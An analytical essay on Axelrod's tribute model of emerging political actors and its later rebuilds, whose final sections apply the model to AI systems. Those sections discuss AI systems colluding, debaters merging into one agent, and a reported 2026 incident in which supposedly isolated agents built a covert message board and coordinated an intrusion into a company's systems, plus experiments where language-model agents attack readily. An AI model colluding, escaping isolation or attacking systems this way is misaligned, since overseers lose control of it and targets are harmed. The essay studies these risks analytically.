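A division of labour helped Athens dominate its allies. Thucydides wrote that many of them disliked military service and paid money instead of supplying ships. Athens used the money to enlarge its own fleet, so when these allies revolted, they lacked the ships and experience to resist. In the tribute model, payments also strengthen the receiver and weaken the payer, but a payer never gives up its means of fighting as part of the arrangement and can use whatever wealth it has left in its next war.

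Athens also intervened when its allies fought each other. In 440 BC, league members Samos and Miletus went to war over the town of Priene. Miletus was losing and complained to Athens, which sent a fleet to Samos and replaced its government with a democracy. Samos then revolted. After a siege of about nine months, it had to tear down its walls, surrender its fleet and repay the cost of the war. In Axelrod's model, the strongest member would have done nothing if it had been equally committed to Samos and Miletus.

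Athens faced repeated rebellions, including those of Naxos, Thasos, Mytilene and Samos. It therefore did worse than the simulated clusters on the criterion of little rebellion, although it had many more of the institutions of a single political actor. This may be partly because Athens demanded more of its allies. It disarmed cities and changed their constitutions, which gave them reasons to revolt that the model's strongest members never create. A lack of rebellion can therefore indicate weak control as well as strong control.

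### Do real empires meet these standards?

Axelrod could reply that many empires also lacked a common treasury or a way for their members to decide together, so requiring every political actor to resemble a modern state would exclude much of political history. He was modelling a core that dominates its neighbours, which may want little from them beyond tribute and military support. The Aztec empire left many local rulers in place as long as they paid tribute, and Britain let hundreds of Indian princes keep their own courts and revenues.

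This is a good reply to the demand for shared institutions. List and Pettit's account doesn't require equality or democracy either, and Pettit's version allows members to acquiesce involuntarily. A conqueror who decides for everyone could serve as an empire's authorised spokesperson.

The reply is less convincing about decisions on war. Britain let the Indian princes keep much of their internal authority, but it took control of their foreign relations and did not allow them to fight each other. A cluster's strongest member lacks these powers. It can't stop a poor member from starting a war with outsiders, and at full commitment it doesn't stop wars between its followers.

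Some looser unions did give their members a lot of freedom to fight. The princes of the Holy Roman Empire had their own armies, made alliances with foreign powers and sometimes fought each other. The empire may be the best historical precedent for treating a cluster as a political actor. But it also had an assembly and courts that claimed authority over its members, and historians still argue about whether it was a state.

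Calling one of Axelrod's clusters a single actor overstates how far its members have merged, because each member still makes its own decisions about war and peace. The clusters are closer to durable military alliances, each with one or more dominant members that collect tribute. They are more than the temporary coalitions of game theory, since their members can stay bound together for centuries without an agreement.

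## Do the results hold when the model is changed or rebuilt?

Axelrod based his case for the emergence of new political actors on five runs with ten actors arranged in a circle, all with the same settings. He called the settings "somewhat arbitrary" and said he chose them for convenience. He also used further runs to answer six "what if" questions, but gave each answer only a sentence or two, with no statistics. He left open how the number of actors affects the model, among other questions. Researchers have since built two other versions, one in 2018 with real countries and one in 2024 with a hundred actors.

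### A norms model that failed in longer runs

Rebuilding a different Axelrod model showed why five runs are weak evidence. In 1986, Axelrod published a simulation of social norms with 20 players. In each round, every player has a chance to cheat. A player that cheats gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. A player that sees the cheating can punish it, in which case the punisher loses 2 points and the cheat loses 9. Players differ in how readily they cheat (boldness) and how readily they punish (vengefulness). After each four-round generation, the program copies the most successful players, drops the least successful and makes a few random changes.

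Axelrod concluded that cooperation would usually collapse, because punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff and vengeful players tend to die out. He then added "metanorms", under which players could also punish anyone who saw cheating and did not punish it. In five runs of 100 generations, cooperation took hold every time.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both versions and ran each one 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The first conclusion held, but the second reversed. With metanorms, cooperation was almost always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. When almost nobody cheats, almost nobody gets punished for failing to punish, so vengefulness can drift down without penalty. If cheating returns while vengefulness is low, there is too little punishment to stop it.

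The results also depended on the model's settings. When Galan and Izquierdo cut what players lose by giving and receiving metanorm punishments to a tenth, cooperation collapsed quickly. When they raised the gain from cheating from 3 to 10, cooperation survived in almost every run. This surprising result occurs because a stronger temptation keeps a little cheating going, so players who fail to punish it keep getting caught. They did not blame Axelrod, since nobody had the computing power for such tests in 1986.

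Some of Axelrod's other early results have been reproduced. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament* (2025) recreates his second Prisoner's Dilemma tournament from the surviving code of the competing strategies, and Tit for Tat wins again.

Axelrod ran the tribute model for up to ten times the standard length, and wars kept recurring. But he reported no runs with a different harvest, tribute or rate of damage.

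### Real alliances and real steel

Walbert, Caton and Norgaard (2018), in *Countries as Agents in a Global-Scale Computational Model*, replaced the ten similar actors with real countries. They started the model from data for 1945, 1960, 1980 and 2007. They measured a country's wealth by its iron and steel output. A country's allies were those it had formal defence pacts with, and each alliance's strength depended on how long the pact had lasted. In each simulated year, 23 randomly chosen countries got a turn, because the four real years averaged about 23 militarised disputes.

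They also changed several rules:

- Tribute is a share of the target's wealth, between 10% and 100%, instead of a fixed 250.
- Allies help only the target, and the pacts never change during a run.
- Once one country has paid another, the two never threaten each other again, but the payment does not oblige them to help each other in war.
- A setting called "democratic efficiency" controls how reliably governments act on their calculations. When it is low, demanders often fail to carry out their threats.

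Walbert and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of tribute rate and efficiency. A typical run began with many wars, sometimes lasting many years, and then settled into a fixed hierarchy of countries that paid tribute and countries that collected it. After that, wealth grew only by the yearly increase. One country usually came to dominate, though in many runs the United States and Russia opposed each other. Only a strong opposing alliance could check the richest country. In the 1980 data, for example, Russia was the strongest, but the United States and Japan together could resist it.

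Axelrod's model usually doesn't settle down like this, and the changed rules explain the difference. In his version, an actor can pay a neighbour one year, fight it the next and later join a cluster against it. In the 2018 version, every payment permanently rules out conflict between one pair of countries. The number of pairs is finite, so the demands eventually stop. Overstretch cannot build up either, because allies that fight together do not become more committed to each other.

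The 2018 version therefore doesn't show that the original is more stable than Axelrod thought. It also can't show whether clusters emerge, because its starting data already include the alliances.

It does offer evidence about the size of the tribute. Higher rates usually led to more wars and lower total wealth. The target's decision rule helps to explain why. A target loses 25% of the demander's wealth if it fights, so it pays when:

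tribute rate × target's wealth < 25% × demander's wealth

| Tribute rate | The target pays if its wealth is less than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 times the demander's |
| 25% | the demander's |
| 50% | half the demander's |
| 100% | a quarter of the demander's |

If countries make demands only of weaker ones, as in Axelrod's model, every target prefers paying to fighting when the tribute rate is 25% or less. Wars then occur only when governments depart from their calculations. As the rate rises above 25%, more targets have a reason to fight.

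When one country was much richer than the rest, like the United States in 1945 or China in 2007, total wealth instead rose again as the rate approached 100%. This happened because the early wars and payments took nearly everything from the weaker countries and left them unable to fight later.

Part of the damage from high tribute may come from another rule change. In the 2018 version, an ally loses everything it contributes to a war, whereas in Axelrod's model it loses only a quarter of its contribution if the war is evenly matched.

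Varying the efficiency setting also tests Axelrod's assumption that a demander always fights if the target refuses to pay. When Walbert and colleagues set efficiency below 0.1, the number of wars fell sharply and total wealth rose quickly, even at the highest tribute rates. Much of the destruction in a tribute system therefore depends on demanders always carrying out their threats.

Countries that started rich tended to end up richest, though not in every run. Axelrod found no such advantage, but his actors all started with between 300 and 500 units of wealth, whereas the United States in 1945 was far richer than every other country. Both findings can be right if an initial lead helps much only when it is large.

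### A hundred actors

Minta Gómez kept much closer to the original rules in the 2024 rebuild, an undergraduate thesis at Yachay Tech University in Ecuador. The hundred actors occupy a 10-by-10 grid with joined edges, so each has four neighbours. There are 33 turns a year instead of 3, which gives each actor about as many turns as before. The harvest, tribute, rate of damage and starting wealths are unchanged. Minta Gómez ran this version 50 times for 1,000 years, then did the same with the fully connected network. These are averages for the last 500 years:

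| | Grid | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| Total wealth | 270,000 | 1,900 |
| Wealth per actor | 2,700 | 19 |
| Total wealth as a share of what there would be without wars | 18% | 0.1% |
| Inequality (Gini index) | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Fights per year | 7.9 | 19.6 |
| Share of turns that led to a fight | 24% | 60% |

The hundred actors on the fully connected network ended up with surprisingly little wealth. Together they started with about 40,000 and harvested 2,000 a year, but after more than 500 years they held less than one year's harvest.

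The grid runs had much in common with Axelrod's. Minta Gómez illustrated the commitments in one of these runs. A few neighbours had ties by year 10, and recognisable groups had formed by year 50. By year 100, the grid had split into two clusters with no ties between them, much like population 2 in the original. There were still two clusters centuries later, though some actors had changed sides. Groups also formed on the fully connected network, but they took longer to separate.

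This is encouraging for Axelrod's main result, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect from fifty runs. The thesis shows how commitments developed in only one run of each kind. Minta Gómez also identified clusters with a standard algorithm that finds groups with unusually many ties among their members. Axelrod's 50% rule is much stricter because it applies to every pair of members, which means 1,225 pairs in a cluster of 50 actors. The thesis doesn't report whether the large clusters satisfied this rule.

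The grid runs also varied as much as Axelrod's did. In one, total wealth stayed below about 150,000 for the first 600 years, then doubled, and fell sharply near the end. In another, the actors remained very poor for 300 years, and their wealth later peaked at about 400,000. In a third, wealth reached about 300,000 by around year 360, then collapsed and stayed lower.

Both networks were very unequal. The Gini index is 0 if all actors have the same wealth and approaches 1 if one actor has everything. The index would be 0.86 if 14 of the 100 actors shared all the wealth equally and the other 86 had nothing, and 0.72 if 28 actors shared it equally.

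Minta Gómez suggested that the fully connected network was more equal because wealth could flow more easily between actors. A simpler explanation is that the network was poor. If the average actor has a wealth of 19, most of it must come from recent harvests, which are the same for everyone.

Most wars on the grid were small, and wars involving most of the hundred actors were rare. The number of participants fitted a power law with a cut-off at large sizes better than a pure power law. In a power law, large events are much rarer than small ones, but not as rare as in a bell curve. On the fully connected network, a log-normal curve fitted better than the power law with a cut-off. Minta Gómez didn't try the log-normal curve on the war sizes from the grid, so it's unclear whether the two networks produce different kinds of distribution.

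The most destructive wars on the grid tended to come in bursts separated by long quiet periods. Axelrod's population 1 had the same pattern on a smaller scale, with seven general wars between years 911 and 918.

### What happens when everyone can reach everyone?

The original and the rebuild disagree most clearly on the fully connected network. Axelrod, who compared this case to sea power, found that a single powerful actor tended to dominate and that commitments were relatively dense. Minta Gómez also found dense commitments, but all the actors were poor and none dominated for long. For his runs, Axelrod probably used a switch in the program on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site that removes the need for allies to form an unbroken chain.

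A likely cause is the number of actors. Minta Gómez raised the number of turns per year roughly in proportion, but this keeps only some features of the model the same:

| | 10 actors, 3 turns a year | 100 actors, 33 turns a year |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per actor per year | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Harvest of all actors, per turn | 67 | 61 |
| Harvest of one actor, per turn | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| Most that one actor can collect in an average year, as a share of all harvests | 38% | 4% |

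The last row shows why it is harder for one actor to dominate when there are a hundred. In the original, the limit of 250 per turn lets the most successful extorter take more than a third of all new wealth. In the rebuild, that actor can take only a twenty-fifth, and the other 99 keep or fight over the rest.

The third row helps explain the poverty. On a grid, most wars are local, so the extra wars are spread over the extra actors. On a fully connected network, an actor can join a war anywhere, and there can be 33 wars between harvests instead of three. The curve Minta Gómez fitted to the war sizes implies an average of roughly 20 to 25 participants. With almost 20 wars a year, the average actor fought in four or five. In the ten-actor model, nobody can fight in more than three.

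Even one war a year is enough to stop an actor from growing rich. Suppose an actor with 1,000 is only 10% committed to the leader of its side, the lowest commitment at which it would join. It contributes 100 to the war. If the two sides are equally strong, it loses a quarter of that, or 25, which is more than its harvest of 20. Unless it also collects tribute, it gets poorer.

Poverty then leads to more war, because a target with less than 250 refuses to pay unless the demander's side is at least four times as strong, whereas a target with 1,000 or more always pays. The rules therefore seem to allow two self-sustaining conditions, one poor and violent and the other rich and peaceful. Axelrod's population 2 reached the rich one by year 200, while the fully connected network of a hundred actors remained in the poor one. Neither Axelrod nor Minta Gómez tested this explanation.

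Reducing the number of turns would not make the two models equivalent. With a hundred actors and only three turns a year, each actor would wait an average of 33 years for a turn. Demands could transfer at most 750 a year, compared with a harvest of 2,000, so tribute could no longer make one actor dominant. A modeller who adds actors can keep either the number of turns per actor or the number of wars between harvests the same, but not both.

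It would be easy to check whether the number of actors is responsible, because Minta Gómez's code takes that number as an input and divides it by three to get the turns per year. Entering 10 and choosing the fully connected network would reproduce the conditions of Axelrod's test. If one actor then dominated, both results would hold. If not, there would be reason to doubt Axelrod's claim, since he gave no figures and didn't say how many runs he did. The thesis doesn't report this test.

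Axelrod also guessed that a two-dimensional map would fall between the circle and the fully connected case in both the dominance of one actor and the density of commitments. The rebuild cannot settle this because Minta Gómez did not run a hundred actors in a circle. The grid was more unequal than the fully connected network, which seems to count against the guess, but the comparison is misleading because actors on the network were extremely poor.

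### Which settings matter?

Minta Gómez also varied the damage, harvest and tribute, but in a simplified model. Under the standard rule, a demander must work out the alliances for up to 99 possible targets, which was too slow for so many runs. In the simplified model, the demander considers one random target and makes a demand if the score is positive. Each extra step of distance roughly halves an actor's chance of being considered, to match the pattern of fights in the grid runs. Allies no longer have to form an unbroken chain.

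For the first tests, Minta Gómez ran each setting five times for about 6,000 years:

| Setting | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Damage, as a share of the other side's strength | 0% | Little inequality |
| | 25% (standard) | High inequality that kept fluctuating |
| | 50%, 57%, 100% | High inequality that became fairly stable |
| Harvest per actor | 0 | One or two actors ended up with everything |
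| | 50 | High inequality that kept fluctuating |
| | 100, 150, 200 | Lower, stable inequality |

Axelrod's first conclusion was that his model usually doesn't settle down. These tests suggest that the conclusion depends on his choice of settings. In the simplified model, either doubling the damage or multiplying the harvest by five made the system much calmer.

The rules suggest why. A lone target always pays once the demander's side is strong enough to do at least 250 of damage. In general:

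strength needed = full tribute ÷ damage rate

years of harvest needed = strength needed ÷ harvest

With the standard settings, an actor needs a strength of 1,000, or 50 years of harvests, to collect tribute without a fight. Doubling the damage rate to 50% halves this to 25 years, and raising the harvest to 100 instead cuts it to 10 years. The sooner actors reach this strength, the less time they spend in destructive wars. The formula is only a rough guide, however, since it gives 20 years for a harvest of 50, yet those runs kept fluctuating.

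A large harvest also limits how much inequality tribute can cause. With 33 turns a year, a hundred actors can collect at most 8,250 in tribute. That is enough to take their entire standard harvest of 2,000, but not the 10,000 they would produce if each harvested 100. The threshold should be a harvest of about 83 per actor. Minta Gómez found that commitments changed most erratically when the harvest was below about 90, which is close to this estimate.

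Tribute and harvest also matter mainly in relation to each other, because the model has no natural unit of wealth. Multiplying the starting wealths, the tribute and the harvest by ten would not change any decision. Doubling the tribute therefore has the same effect as halving both the harvest and the starting wealths. Consistent with this, Minta Gómez found that a higher tribute required a higher harvest to produce the same level of equality.

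Those results come from a second set of tests, which varied two settings at a time with 20 runs for each combination. Minta Gómez ignored roughly the first 300 years of each run and averaged the next 300. But in the longer tests of damage, the largest fluctuations lasted about 3,000 years. The second set may therefore describe an early stage of the model instead of its long-run behaviour.

These tests measured inequality and how quickly commitments changed, but not whether clusters formed. Minta Gómez deliberately kept the 10-point change in commitment, and Walbert and colleagues used fixed alliances. So we don't know whether clusters would still form if, for example, a shared fight added only 2 points or commitments faded over time. These are probably the most important settings to vary in a model of how new actors emerge.

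### Related models from 2025 and 2026

No later rebuild of the tribute model appears to exist, but modellers have continued to study similar questions with different assumptions. In *Power Consolidation*, Polborn and Polborn (2025) analysed three rational actors who share the benefits of office in an authoritarian state and can fight to remove each other. Two of them may form a coalition even though both foresee that they will turn on each other if they win. Joint action against a third party can therefore arise without the rules of thumb or the lasting commitments in Axelrod's model.

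*MASS* (2026) describes a simulation of state formation in which agents start without a government and gain resources through conflict and cooperation. They put about 23% of their resources into conflict at first, and less than 10% once a government had emerged. In the tribute model, fighting can also decline, and it stopped altogether in population 2, but no separate government emerges. The nearest equivalent is a cluster's strongest member, which can usually prevent a fight among the others by taking sides.

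## What would the model say about cooperating AI systems?

Nobody appears to have published work applying the tribute model to AI systems. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), which is among the closest recent work, uses agents built on language models to simulate how political parties form coalitions, but it covers negotiation rather than extortion. The rest of this section is therefore inferred from Axelrod's rules. It describes what would happen if AI systems behaved like his actors, and is not evidence that they do.

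### Translating the elements

| In the model | Closest AI counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A system with its own goals and resources | Unknown |
| Wealth | Computing power and money | Good |
| | Access to accounts, data and tools | Poor |
| Tribute | Resources given up under threat | Good for the payment, unknown for the tie it creates |
| Fight | A cyberattack, or a costly contest over resources | Poor |
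| Commitment | Readiness to support another system | Unknown |
| Contiguity | Which systems can reach each other | Poor for a circle, good for a network of permissions |

Deciding what counts as an actor is hard. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) consider a planner, an executor and a reviewer that write code together. Because the three have different jobs but no objectives of their own, they treat the whole system as the smallest unit that acts independently. They also regard trading programs with fixed strategies as a society of the firms that run them. By this standard, an actor could be a fleet of thousands of agents, or the company behind it. A modeller who counted each agent separately would find "clusters" that someone had designed rather than ones that had emerged.

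Computing power and money fit the model's wealth fairly well, since an owner can measure them, transfer them and use them in a conflict. Access fits badly because an agent that hands over a password under threat strengthens the receiver without losing its own access. People and companies also own most of these resources and can take them back, whereas the model has no authority above the actors.

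AI systems could plausibly make payments under threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI agents that can commit themselves to a course of action could make more credible threats. Its example is ransomware, which works better if the attacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's data. But Axelrod's rule that a payment makes both sides more willing to support each other is much more doubtful for AI systems. Even for states, he supported it only with general reasoning and the example of Latin American countries in the Second World War.

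Fights are a poor match because damage in the model depends on the attacker's strength, whereas a small group of hackers can do great harm to a large company. The company's computers also usually survive. Without a link between strength and damage, a lone target would have no reason to give in exactly when the demander's side reaches 1,000.

Commitment in Axelrod's model depends on past payments and fights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), an analysis of how AI might advance beyond human-level ability, says that current training produces models with frozen parameters and that researchers are still trying to add continual learning. An AI system with frozen parameters would build up commitment only if it kept records of past dealings and acted on them.

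Permissions and network connections limit which other systems an AI system can reach, so a modeller could replace Axelrod's circle with a map of these links. The map might be wrong, though. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) reports that in cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared software cache and used it to build a message board. The choice of map matters because when every actor could reach every other, Axelrod found that one tended to dominate, whereas in the 2024 rebuild everyone became poor.

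### Systems from one developer

Two neighbours that started with a 10% tie usually prospered in Axelrod's runs. Systems from one developer might start with a similar tie because they share training or because the developer instructs them to cooperate. If *k* such systems stand next to each other, each with the same wealth, and one of them makes a demand of an outsider:

strength of their side = wealth × (1 + (*k* − 1) × commitment)

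Suppose every system has 400. A lone outsider pays without a fight once the other side's strength reaches 1,000, so the number of partners needed depends on their starting commitment:

| Starting commitment | Systems needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16 |
| 25% | 7 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 100% | 3 |

At 10% commitment, the partners have an advantage but still have to fight, because the whole model has only ten actors. Three fully committed systems can collect tribute in the first year without the costly early wars that independent actors go through. A large initial commitment would therefore let them skip a stage of the usual process as well as speed it up.

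If two developers had five systems each, the systems would start in two loose clusters. If all the ties within each cluster were 10%, four fights involving all ten systems would raise those ties to 50%.

This case assumes that the systems have separate resources, that they make their own decisions, and that a common origin makes them support each other against outsiders. The last assumption is the weakest, because two copies of one model may work for rival customers and compete. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists as an open question whether agents trained on similar data are better at cooperating or colluding. Imas and colleagues note that copies can pass each other their complete working state, but also that current AI systems are fairly poor at coordinating.

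### Setting AI systems against one another

People might try to keep a group of AI systems from combining by making them compete. In the model, this works best early. One fight on opposite sides removes a 10% tie, and a fight between two lone actors creates no new ties.

It is much harder once a cluster exists. Suppose five systems are fully committed to each other, they can all reach each other, and someone can provoke fights between system 1 and the others at will:

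| Fight | System 1's opponents | Its commitment to systems 2, 3, 4 and 5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 90%, 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Second | 3, helped by 2 | 80%, 90%, 100%, 100% |
| Third | 4, helped by 2 and 3 | 70%, 80%, 90%, 100% |
| Fourth | 5, helped by 2, 3 and 4 | 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% |
| Sixth | All four | 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% |
| Ninth | All four | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% |

After six fights, system 1 no longer belongs to the same cluster as system 2. It takes nine fights to bring all of system 1's ties below 50%. The other four systems are still fully committed to each other, so the instigator has removed one member and left a bloc of four. If the four had started with weaker ties to each other, fighting system 1 together would have strengthened those ties.

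The model therefore gives a reason to prefer contests between two systems to contests between teams. Debate, a proposed safety method, already has this form, with two AI systems arguing opposite sides so that a judge can find the truth. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out that debate's safety guarantees could fail if the debaters effectively became one agent with some other aim. Under Axelrod's rules, two lone debaters cannot become committed to each other through the contest itself, but they might still collude for reasons the model leaves out.

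The case assumes that AI systems remember who fought beside them and favour those partners later. Axelrod's evidence for this rule came from countries. The case also assumes that the people provoking the fights remain outsiders. If they were a party to the fights, the systems that opposed them would become more committed to one another.

### A strong system with weak partners

A strong AI system could become overstretched if weaker ones could draw on its resources. For example, a company's main agent might let several smaller agents spend from its budget, and one of them might get into a costly bidding war with a rival.

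In the model, a system with wealth of 10,000 and a commitment of 10% contributes 1,000 to a partner's fight. If the sides are evenly matched, it loses 250, the same amount as one full tribute payment. At 100% commitment, it loses 2,500, or ten full payments.

This assumes that support is automatic and that the strong system cannot limit or withdraw it. An owner could easily change that by capping what the main agent commits to each partner. With a cap of 100, the main agent would lose 25 in the evenly matched fight. The owner could also allow support only when someone else attacks the partner, as many real alliances do.

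Such limits matter more if events move too fast for people to intervene. A year in the model has no fixed length, so the seven general wars that ruined actor 5 could correspond to a few minutes among AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites the American stock market crash of May 2010, when the market lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes, partly because of automated trading. It also warns that commitments triggered by a few agents could cascade through a network.

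A human who can stop an automatic response may also choose not to. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defence system targeted a British plane. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it, and it killed both people on board.

### Which assumptions are most likely to fail?

Axelrod admitted that his actors know more about each other's commitments than real governments do. AI systems might know even less, because one system could have private instructions to support another. Suppose a demander has wealth of 1,000, its target has 400, and a third system with 3,000 is secretly 20% committed to the target. If the demander knew this, it would see that the two sides were equal and make no demand. Because the commitment is secret, it expects the target to pay. The target knows that it would lose only 100 by fighting, so it refuses. In the war,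 the demander loses 250, the target 100 and the third system 150.

AI systems could also be unusually open with each other. In principle, one agent can read another's code, or run a copy of the other agent to see what it would do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that reading another agent's code had yet to find practical applications. Such openness would bring AI systems closer to Axelrod's assumption than states are, but only where both sides allowed it.

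AI systems may also plan instead of following rules of thumb. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) concluded from tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that language models can reason about goals in competitive settings. Systems that can do this should see that many of the demands in Axelrod's model are futile, and so would start fewer of the wars that build clusters.

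An AI system that plans ahead might also want to pay tribute. In the model, an actor with only 20 can pay all of it to an actor with 10,000 and gain a 10% tie. That tie adds 1,000 to the weaker actor's side in its next fight, fifty times what it paid. Axelrod's actors can't offer tribute unless it is demanded, but a planning system would look for a way to do so. A strong system that also planned ahead might refuse the payment because the tie could draw it into wars.

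Enforceable agreements would change the model even more. In Axelrod's example of an overconfident demander, the fight costs the demander 100 and the target 125. Both would do better if the target paid any amount below 125 in return for peace. They can't agree to this because the demand is fixed and nobody can guarantee that the demander won't return. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* discusses mechanisms that could give AI agents new ways to make agreements and delegate decisions. These could prevent wars, but they could also make extortion more profitable, since a target has more reason to pay if the payment reliably buys peace.

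The model also has a fixed list of ten actors, whereas AI systems can copy themselves and might merge. If an actor in the model could split in two, it would get twice as many harvests and turns, so splitting would be an easy way to grow. Real copies need computing power, which limits this advantage but doesn't remove it. If two AI systems merged by replacing themselves with a third that pursued an agreed mixture of their goals, the result would be a single actor from the start, with no need for ties between its parts. The tribute model can't represent this because its actors always remain separate.

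### Could a group of AI systems be one agent?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats group-level agency as a distinct danger. A group may have capabilities that its members lack, and it may be useful to describe the group as having a goal that no member has. One termite doesn't aim to build a mound, but attributing this aim to the colony helps predict what it will do. Similarly, moderation bots that each try to increase engagement or filter content could together shift the political views of a social network's users.

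The report called this discussion "necessarily quite speculative" and reported no known case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The July 2026 incident is a better candidate than any available when the report appeared. Imas and colleagues write that after the agents built their message board, 700 of them coordinated an intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They clearly acted together, but it is less clear that they formed a lasting agent with its own goal, since they also shared false beliefs about how their work was being graded.

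Jørgensen and colleagues offer a more precise test. A group counts as one agent if a simpler model that replaces the group with a single rational agent correctly predicts what the group does. The model must also predict how the group's behaviour changes when someone intervenes, for instance by changing the members' preferences.

Jørgensen and colleagues applied the test to a common design for AI systems that learn from rewards. In this design, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Neither part directly maximises reward, but the researchers proved for a simple version that a single reward-maximising agent is still a valid model of the whole system.

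They also simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens decided how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. The baseline ignored the changes:

| How each country decides | Error when each country is one agent | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| It maximises its citizens' total welfare, with payments that encourage honest answers | 0.06 | 1.25 |
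| Median vote | 0.14 | 1.25 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.08 | 4.65 |

So a country with the same citizens can pass or fail the test depending on how it makes decisions. The method that failed is the most similar to how a cluster decides in the tribute model, where a randomly chosen member decides whether to make a demand. The comparison is imperfect because part of the error comes from the random choice itself, and because Axelrod's actors all follow the same rules and so differ less than the citizens do. But members with different wealth and neighbours choose different targets, so the result is another reason to doubt that a cluster is one agent.

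Some theorists go further and treat every agent as a coalition of smaller ones, as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky did with the human mind in the 1980s. This is difficult when the smaller agents have different goals. Suppose two AI systems each aim to get as much computing power as possible, and each values computing power in proportion to the amount it gets. If they merge into an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their values, that agent gives everything to the one with the larger weight. If the weights are equal, every way of dividing the computing power between them gives the same total.

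The two systems might therefore prefer to agree on a fair way of making decisions, such as letting one divide the computing power and the other choose a share. On this view, a group becomes an agent by adopting procedures that give its members no incentive to cheat. Critics object that a single agent with one consistent plan could make all the members better off. That may be true, but the members would have to trust it with power over them. Clusters in the tribute model have no common plan and no procedure for making one.

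*Hierarchical Agency* calls for mathematics that can also describe conflicts between the levels, including when a larger agent gains agency at the expense of its parts. The tribute model captures little of this. The strongest member of a cluster can take the others' wealth, but the others always keep the power to decide when to make demands and whether to pay.

*From AGI to ASI* describes more integrated groups. It suggests that advanced AI systems could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, with beliefs and goals distinct from their members'. Some might be copies of one system under central direction. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. Other groups might coordinate through markets. The paper leaves open whether a group of near-identical systems can achieve more than its members could separately.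 It notes that efficiency gains in today's AI groups often come from working in parallel rather than from specialisation.

Large AI groups might also form without any extortion. Imas and colleagues built an economic model in which firms grow until the difficulty of coordinating outweighs the benefits of dividing up the work. In their main example:

best number of workers = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

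With coordination at 0.75, roughly the human level in the example, the best firm size is 6. At 0.96 it is about 43, and above 1 a larger firm is always more productive per worker. If demand is large enough, one giant AI firm takes over the market. Imas and colleagues stress that this is a scenario and not a forecast. In the tribute model, each member of a cluster harvests 20 regardless of the cluster's size, so joining a group never makes anyone more productive. This is a serious omission for AI, because productivity gives its developers an obvious reason to build large groups.

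*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) also describes a sudden change, this time in a theoretical model of agents that share resources. Agents that all do the same thing interfere with each other, so they benefit from taking different roles. An operator can make them suddenly coordinate just by improving how they communicate. Tests of individual agents would miss the change because the agents stay the same. The tribute model illustrates the same problem, since testing one of its actors alone would reveal nothing about clusters.

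There are several reasons for scepticism. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have not convincingly established when groups of language models become more than loose collections. In September 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown estimated that coordination between agents accounted for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs by leading AI systems. Imas and colleagues cite this estimate and add that agents trained together easily end up working independently.

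Better coordination would not persuade other sceptics. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes a long debate about whether a corporation is an agent in its own right. Some philosophers allow groups only "aggregated" agency, which is just the sum of their members' agency. The dispute is partly about words, since a group of AI systems could be equally dangerous under either description, but the choice affects whether we hold the group or its members responsible.

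Lee and colleagues raise a different doubt, about whether the members were ever separate. They argue that no existing group of AI agents fully qualifies as a society, in part because many of the agents have no objectives of their own. Axelrod asked how independent actors could become one. A thousand copies of an AI working towards one assigned goal may well act as a single agent, but only because their developer built them that way.

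## Do AI agents in experiments form coalitions in this way?

Nobody appears to have run Axelrod's model with AI agents as its ten actors, but researchers have tested several parts of it separately. In a typical experiment, a program describes a situation to a large language model, such as GPT-5, and then carries out the action the language model chooses. These agents decide some things that Axelrod fixed by rule, such as whether to help an ally.

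### Threats and first attacks

Language-model agents attack readily when the rules reward it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had agents choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing. An agent did best by attacking alone and worst by holding back while another attacked, but everyone preferred peace to mutual attack. Any attack ended the game. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games of up to ten periods in every condition:

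| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, length of game unknown | 65% |
| Three agents, length of game unknown | 81.3% |
| Two agents that know there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 42.5% |

Chupilkin links the effect of the third agent to a greater fear of being attacked first. Most of the effect could instead come from having one more agent that might attack. If two agents decide independently and keep the peace in 35% of games, each holds back 59% of the time. Three such agents would all hold back in 21% of games, so war would break out in the other 79%. This estimate is rough because some models attacked much more often than others.

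These agents could not demand payment, but in *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game, they could issue ultimatums. *Age of LLM* counts 59 ultimatums, but the players accepted only 1 of 14 peace offers and 3 of 46 ceasefire offers. In the one peace, GLM 5.2 accepted a draw after DeepSeek announced that it was ready to launch a nuclear strike. A draw earned 1 point and a win 3, so if a loss earned nothing, a player should have accepted a draw only if its chance of winning was below one in three. Like the targets at the start of Axelrod's runs, most players probably had no reason to give in.

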